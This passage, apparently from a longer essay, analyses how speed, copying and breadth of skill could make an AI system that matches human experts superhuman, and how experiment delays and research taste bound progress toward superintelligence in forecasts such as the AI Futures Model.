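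Tenfold speed can't help a system meet the second bar, because that bar compares minds of equal speed. But the faster system does finish work that is hard to divide in much less calendar time than the 200 experts. It still falls far short of the third bar if the 10,000 experts fairly represent what a human organisation can do.

A thousand fast copies could pass the third bar. They pass it as they are on work that is hard to divide. On work that divides perfectly, they pass only if each of their hours is worth 2.3 expert hours, or if there are 2,300 copies instead of a thousand. This assumes that the work is all thinking, with no experiments to wait for, and that the copies are as useful to each other as different people are, though identical minds may share the same blind spots.

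How much of the advantage comes from breadth depends on the starting point, so the credit can't be divided by assigning fixed factors, such as ten for speed, 32 for a thousand copies (the square root of 1,000) and perhaps two for breadth. A thousand fast copies of an oncologist who knows nothing about chips can't design an implant. If adding chip design then makes the implant possible, breadth seems to deserve all the credit. If the starting point is a team that already covers every field, breadth adds only better integration. The dispute about the uniform expert concerns this second comparison, since anyone can hire a chip designer.

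Breadth and copying also strengthen each other. Copies that all understand every field should waste less time explaining things to each other. If that raised the exponent in the square-root rule from 0.5 to 0.7, 1,000 copies would be worth 126 times as much as one copy instead of 32 times, a fourfold gain that requires both breadth and copying.

Speed and copying can create breadth. A hundred copies of the oncologist could each study a different field, and at ten times human speed they would finish ten years of training in one year. Genewein and colleagues expect digital minds to train a specialist by replaying many lifetimes of experience, then run as many copies as they need. Merging a hundred specialists into one mind is untested, though developers have merged five with little loss.

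People also use the word "breadth" for something closer to copying. According to notes on a March 2026 episode of the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, the mathematician Terence Tao holds that humans excel at depth and AI systems at breadth. By breadth he partly means the ability to try all the standard techniques on thousands of problems at once. A single expert in every field would know all the techniques but would have to try them one by one.

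Even if somebody could afford only one copy of the system at first, breadth would be its only advantage for a short time at most. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, running 1,000 copies in five years would cost about as much as running one does today. Developers might spend the savings on bigger models instead, but the system would then gain depth.

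### Why expert parity may never exist as a stage

Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997, decades before they could write a good legal brief. AI systems have reached the top human level at very different times in different fields, and there is no obvious reason they would reach it in the remaining fields at the same time.

Suppose a steadily improving system passes the best human in each of 100 fields on dates that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. On average, the last of these dates falls about 2.5 standard deviations after the mean, so when the system matches the best human in its weakest field, it has been ahead for about 7.5 years in a typical field and 15 years in its strongest. The AI Futures Project's definition of expert parity is looser, covering "virtually all" cognitive tasks. If the system is allowed to remain behind in five fields, it has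 been ahead in a typical field for about five years when it meets the definition. The three-year spread is a guess, but with any large spread the system would still have been ahead in a typical field for years.

Current systems are uneven even within one profession. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how its coding agents perform on the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated success rates without human help of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If a project needed one success of each kind and the two were independent, an agent working alone would complete it about 20% of the time. These rates don't compare agents with people, and serving code may be harder for everyone to write, but they show why a company can use agents constantly and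 still need its engineers. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that some researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents, while OpenAI still calls humans central to AI development.

AI has advanced much faster in mathematics than in other fields, but its progress within mathematics is also uneven, as Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson* (2026) points out. In a public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, summarised in Duke Kunshan University's *AI × LEARNING* (2026), Tao divided mathematical work into stages: solving a problem, verifying the solution, communicating it, digesting it, accepting it and finally putting it into a standard form that others can build on. In the First Proof challenge in May, AI systems solved seven of ten new research problems at a publishable standard, for between $10 and $1,000 each. But AI is mostly speeding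 up the early stages, and Tao considers the last and slowest stage the most valuable. A system that matched the best mathematicians at that stage would probably be far better than them at finding proofs.

The system's abilities could become more even over time because, as Genewein and colleagues note, tasks that still need people become bottlenecks, which increases the pressure to automate them. OpenAI's figures show improvement in one weak area, long tasks. In March 2026 its agents succeeded at 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 13% of those that would take four to eight. By October the rates were 46% and 35%, a proportionally larger rise for the longer tasks. However, researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. Other weaknesses may also be harder to fix with money, especially in fields where it takes years to find out whether an answer was good.

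If AI skills remain uneven across fields, the first system to match experts in every field will also be far above human level in dozens of them, and it will be fast and easy to copy. It could pass the second bar by a wide margin even if its skills never compounded. A forecaster who expects such a system to be vastly superhuman because its skills compound may therefore be right about its ability even if compounding isn't the cause.

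### How much room is there above the best humans?

Depth beyond the human level matters much only in fields where the best humans fall well short of what is possible. In chess, they turned out to fall very short. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, first drafted in 2016, Sotala uses research on expertise to examine whether other fields are similar.

Experts can recognize from stored patterns that something is wrong before they know why. Sotala describes a case in which a fire lieutenant's crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was also too hot for a small kitchen fire, and too quiet. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed just after they left. The fire was in a basement that the lieutenant didn't know existed. With more time, the lieutenant might have worked this out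 from the same clues.

A mind ten times faster could perhaps have worked it out on the spot. That would look like better judgement, even though it required no extra knowledge. The uniform expert at human speed would have to rely on the same uneasy feeling. Speed can therefore improve urgent decisions, but in a ten-year research programme an expert can usually just take longer.

Experts need feedback to build up such patterns, and in some fields they get very little. Sotala reproduces Shanteau's 1992 list, in which weather forecasters, chess masters, physicists and accountants perform well, and clinical psychologists, parole officers, intelligence analysts and stock brokers perform badly. In some fields, experienced people are not much better than novices.

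In fields where even the best humans do badly, matching them is a modest achievement, so the uniform expert would be weak in many fields while still equalling everyone in them. Whether an AI system could do much better depends on why people do badly. If they lack feedback, sharing experience between copies should help a great deal. A psychiatrist who follows 100 new patients a year would need 1,000 years to see as many as 1,000 copies see in one, and each copy could learn from all of those patients. If outcomes are mostly unpredictable, more cases won't help much. Stock prices are probably an example, because traders quickly eliminate any pattern they find by trading on it. Knowing other fields doesn't help much in either case, unless one of them offers a better way to measure what matters.

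Sotala accepts that prediction has limits. Small errors grow, and for many kinds of forecast, looking further ahead requires exponentially more measurements. For example, if errors in a weather model double every two days, forecasting ten days further with the same accuracy requires starting data 32 times as precise. But Sotala points out that humans aren't necessarily near these limits, and concludes that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence.

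Forecasting world events would be a good test, because Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully beat trained human teams at it. Suppose a team of professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems answered the same questions and tied.

A tie could mean that both teams had reached the limit of what the evidence allows, or that the AI systems were still improving and happened to be level with the professionals that year. Only repeated contests could show which. If the AI systems then pulled clearly ahead, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been wrong about forecasting.

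A tie would also be weak evidence that breadth helps little, because language models have read far more about nearly every subject than a team of people could. Perhaps the models' judgement would be worse and their knowledge would make up for it. Or perhaps a good forecaster can get most of the useful knowledge about a question from a few hours of reading, in which case a lifetime's expertise in each subject would add little.

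### Waiting for the world

Genewein and colleagues stress that even an ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. Some of the limits they list are remote, such as the speed of light and mathematical questions that no program can answer. Others would slow down ordinary projects. An ASI couldn't speed up experiments on living things, economies or the weather unless it had a simulation accurate enough to replace them. Reasoning alone couldn't give it measurements that nobody has made, and building things would still take time, energy and materials.

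Suppose a new drug takes ten years, of which four go on thinking and planning and six on three trials that each last two years. Thinking ten times faster cuts the total to 6.4 years. Thinking a million times faster cuts it to six. In general, if waiting takes up a share *w* of a project and thinking becomes *k* times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*k*)

times faster, which can never exceed 1/*w*. Here that limit is 1.7.

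Copies can run more trials at once if somebody pays for them, but they can't shorten a trial. The best way to save time is to need fewer trials. In the example, once thinking is ten times faster, further speed can save at most five months, while avoiding one trial saves two years. Breadth might help here because someone expert in pharmacology, genetics and statistics may design one trial that answers two questions, although a good team also designs trials together.

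People also cause delays. Tao warned of a shift from scarce to abundant proofs, and the website that tracks Erdős's problems already has dozens of AI proofs that nobody has vouched for. Regulators, customers and colleagues also need time to understand what a system has produced, whether one mind or a thousand produced it.

When a project consists mainly of waiting for experimental results, speed loses most of its value, copying keeps some if there are enough laboratories, and choosing the right experiments becomes more valuable. A company running fast copies of an AI that is a merely good scientist might then gain more from improving its judgement than from buying more computers.

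### From expert parity to superintelligence

Judgement about experiments is also central to the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI systems might go from automating AI research to ASI. Its term for this is "research taste", meaning skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. In the model, progress depends on research taste multiplied by the rate at which a company can run experiments. Faster coding raises that rate at first, but further improvements in coding help less and less as the company runs short of computing power for experiments.

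Better AI systems have better taste, which leads to better systems, while good ideas become harder to find. If *m* is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of the model's measure of AI capability, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, each doubling of research speed takes

*b* = 2^(*β*/*m* − 1)

times as long as the one before, when taste alone is improving. With the median estimates, *β* is 0.315 and *m* is 0.248, so *b* is about 1.2. If the first doubling took a year, five would take about 7.4 years. With *b* at 0.7, which matches the project's earlier and more aggressive forecast, five would take 2.8 years. Doublings get faster in 38% of the AI Futures Project's simulations. In the rest, reaching ASI quickly requires help from growing computing power or better coding.

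METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, built a timelines model that doesn't separate taste from software engineering. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) therefore treats the model as a forecast of when AI research becomes automated, not of how quickly ASI follows. It adds that ASI could come sooner than the model implies if superhuman taste made research far more efficient.

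The AI Futures Model assumes that AI can become much better at research than the best human researchers. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised one forecaster's estimate of the value the top researcher gets from each experiment, from 3.7 times what the median researcher gets to 4 times. A later milestone in the model, the superintelligent AI researcher, is ahead of the top researcher by twice the gap between the top and the median. If each gap multiplies the value of an experiment by 4, this system would get 16 times as much value from each experiment as the best human. This is an extrapolation, since nobody has observed a researcher who gets that much from an experiment. The model also includes a ceiling on intelligence.

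The published odds start from the full automation of coding, an earlier milestone than expert parity. In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 30% chance that ASI would follow within a year and a 60% chance within three. Expert parity across virtually all tasks includes coding, so the step from there to ASI should take no longer, and these odds imply at least a 30% chance that it takes under a year. The 2026 update makes very fast transitions less likely because it counts the time developers need to retrain their models. Another forecaster, Brendan, also allows for unknown delays by setting a minimum of six months between automated coding and expert parity in a quarter of the simulations. All the updated forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible.

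Breadth plays almost no part in these calculations. The model has no variable for the number of fields a system has mastered, and nothing in it makes oncology more useful to a system that also knows chip design. It tracks skill at AI research and translates that only roughly into general ability. The only skills that compound in the model are coding and research taste, which belong to the same profession.

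Breadth does affect Lifland's forecast, through an adjustment made by hand. The model alone gives a 43% chance that ASI follows automated coding within three years. Lifland raises this to 60%, largely because AI systems could also automate chip design, chip production and much of the economy, which a system expert only in AI research couldn't do. But this effect doesn't require a single system to combine those fields, because separate AI specialists in chips, factories and energy would also increase the supply of computing power.
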